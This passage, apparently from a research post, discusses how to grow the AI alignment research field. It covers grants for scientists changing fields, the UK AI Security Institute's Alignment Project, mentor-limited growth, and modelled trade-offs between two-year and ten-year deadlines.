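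Moving into alignment is probably easier for many scientists than changing topic in biomedicine. A mathematician has no laboratory to rebuild, and a machine-learning researcher can keep using most of the same tools. Those who need to learn the field first might benefit from a grant that pays for the learning. Myers knows of no grant that pays scientists only to change their laboratory's focus, without requiring new results. An alignment funder could offer a year's salary for reading, visiting a research group and trying small projects, without expecting papers. This would give scientists time to get through the early period when, according to the research on pivots, their work tends to have less impact.

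Funders could also look for people who find it easier to change fields. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023), a study of physicists' careers, found that those with more varied knowledge and collaborators were more likely to change topic. Collaborators mattered more as physicists moved further from their specialty. Experts on particle colliders rarely moved, possibly because large investments in machines like the Large Hadron Collider had given them secure long-term work. So an outsider who has changed fields before and has an alignment researcher to work with may be a better choice than a more famous scientist without either advantage.

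### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute has already tried to bring established researchers into the field on a fairly large scale. According to *The Alignment Project*, the institute's first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers can also get computing power, as well as advice from the institute's alignment team, both in shaping their projects and as the work develops.

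At $4 million each, £27 million would pay for only about nine scientists to change direction by 30%. The Alignment Project funded more than 60 projects, so many of the researchers probably needed a smaller change than Myers's biomedical scientists, or already wanted to work on alignment. The scheme also requires little time from experienced alignment researchers. An hour of advice a week for each of 60 projects would occupy one and a half full-time people.

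Some of the money comes from AI companies. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and Anthropic and Microsoft also support the fund. Their support lets outside teams test approaches that the companies may not be trying, as Glaese hopes. It could also make the fund dependent on companies whose priorities change, though the fund has more than a dozen other backers.

So far the scheme's main weakness is that researchers can't count on it to continue. The government announced in its press release that a second round would open in summer 2026. The UK AI Security Institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme that year, although it expects to offer other academic grants. A professor with a one-off grant has good reason to keep their old research going so they can return to it fully when the money ends.

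It is too early to judge the results, since the government announced the first grants only in February 2026. A better test would be to check in 2030 how many grant-holders still work on alignment with funding from other sources, and how many have trained students in it. Counting papers would be less informative, because the grants pay for papers.

### Growth tied to the supply of mentors

The field could also grow no faster than its capacity for supervision. Each fellowship would admit only as many people as its mentors could supervise well, and spend any leftover money on finding mentors or freeing up their time. In the earlier illustrative model, the number of mentors grew by 6.5% a year without outside recruits and by about 14% with them. Both rates are slower than the field's recent growth, but newcomers would be less likely to end up without a supervisor.

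Programmes would first have to find out how many fellows a mentor can supervise well. They could vary the number and compare how independently fellows worked a year later. If fellows who shared a mentor with three others did as well as those who shared with one other, the programme could expand.

The drawback of this rule is that today's mentors mostly teach today's directions. In the example with τ = 200, a field that grew from 100 people to 200 should put about 31 of them on the second direction. If all the mentors work on the first, the second will get nobody. Senior recruits from other fields are particularly useful here because they can start a group in a direction where alignment has no mentors. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* reaches a similar conclusion from the difficulty of moving scientists between methods, and stresses planning whom to recruit and how to train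 them.

### Two years or ten

The best choice also depends on how soon the field needs answers. Suppose a workable direction needs 400 person-years of work to have a 63% chance of success. Then τ, the number of people needed for that chance, is 200 with a two-year deadline and 40 with a ten-year deadline. The first two rows of the earlier table can describe the same field of 100 people with these two deadlines. If the field has two years, everyone should work on the more promising direction, for a 24% chance of success. If it has ten years, 36 people should work on the other direction, and the chance is 66%.

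The deadline matters just as much for recruitment. Suppose the field can add 300 newcomers at once. During training, each takes up a tenth of an existing researcher's time and produces nothing, and afterwards each produces as much as an existing researcher. The table shows the chance of success with the best split in each case.

| Recruitment | Two years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No newcomers | 24% | 66% |
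| 300 newcomers who need one year of training | 43% | 89% |
| 300 newcomers who need two years of training | 18% | 89% |

With two years left, newcomers who need one year of training greatly improve the field's chances, but those who need two years reduce them, because they take up researchers' time and finish training just as the deadline arrives. With ten years left, both groups are well worth having, and the extra year of training barely matters.

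A funder who doesn't know the deadline can still use these numbers. Recruiting people who need two years of training lowers the field's chance of success by 6 percentage points if the deadline is in two years and raises it by 23 points if the deadline is in ten. If those are the only possibilities, recruiting them improves the overall chance of success as long as the ten-year deadline has a probability above about 20%. The real threshold is higher, since the example leaves out the cost of 300 salaries and assumes that newcomers become as good as existing researchers.

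A short deadline favours recruits who can start almost immediately, such as machine-learning researchers who already work on nearby problems. New grant schemes may be too slow. The Alignment Project opened for applications in July 2025 and announced its first grants almost seven months later, a delay that would use up more than a quarter of a two-year deadline. When time is short, researchers should also share results quickly, although Zollman's simulations suggest that doing so makes them more likely to agree on the wrong answer. Kitcher found that when acting immediately is valuable enough, a community may do better to commit to the theory more likely to be true.

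A ten-year deadline leaves time to train new mentors, help scientists from other fields move into alignment research, and test unpopular ideas fairly. Research agents could partly substitute for extra years by letting the field do more work before the deadline.

If the field may have either a few years or many, it could divide the work by experience. Experienced researchers could concentrate on the most promising direction, because their work will matter even if time is short. Beginners could spread out across the other directions, provided someone there can supervise them. Beginners' research will matter only if the field has many years, and in that case the field should be exploring more than one direction.
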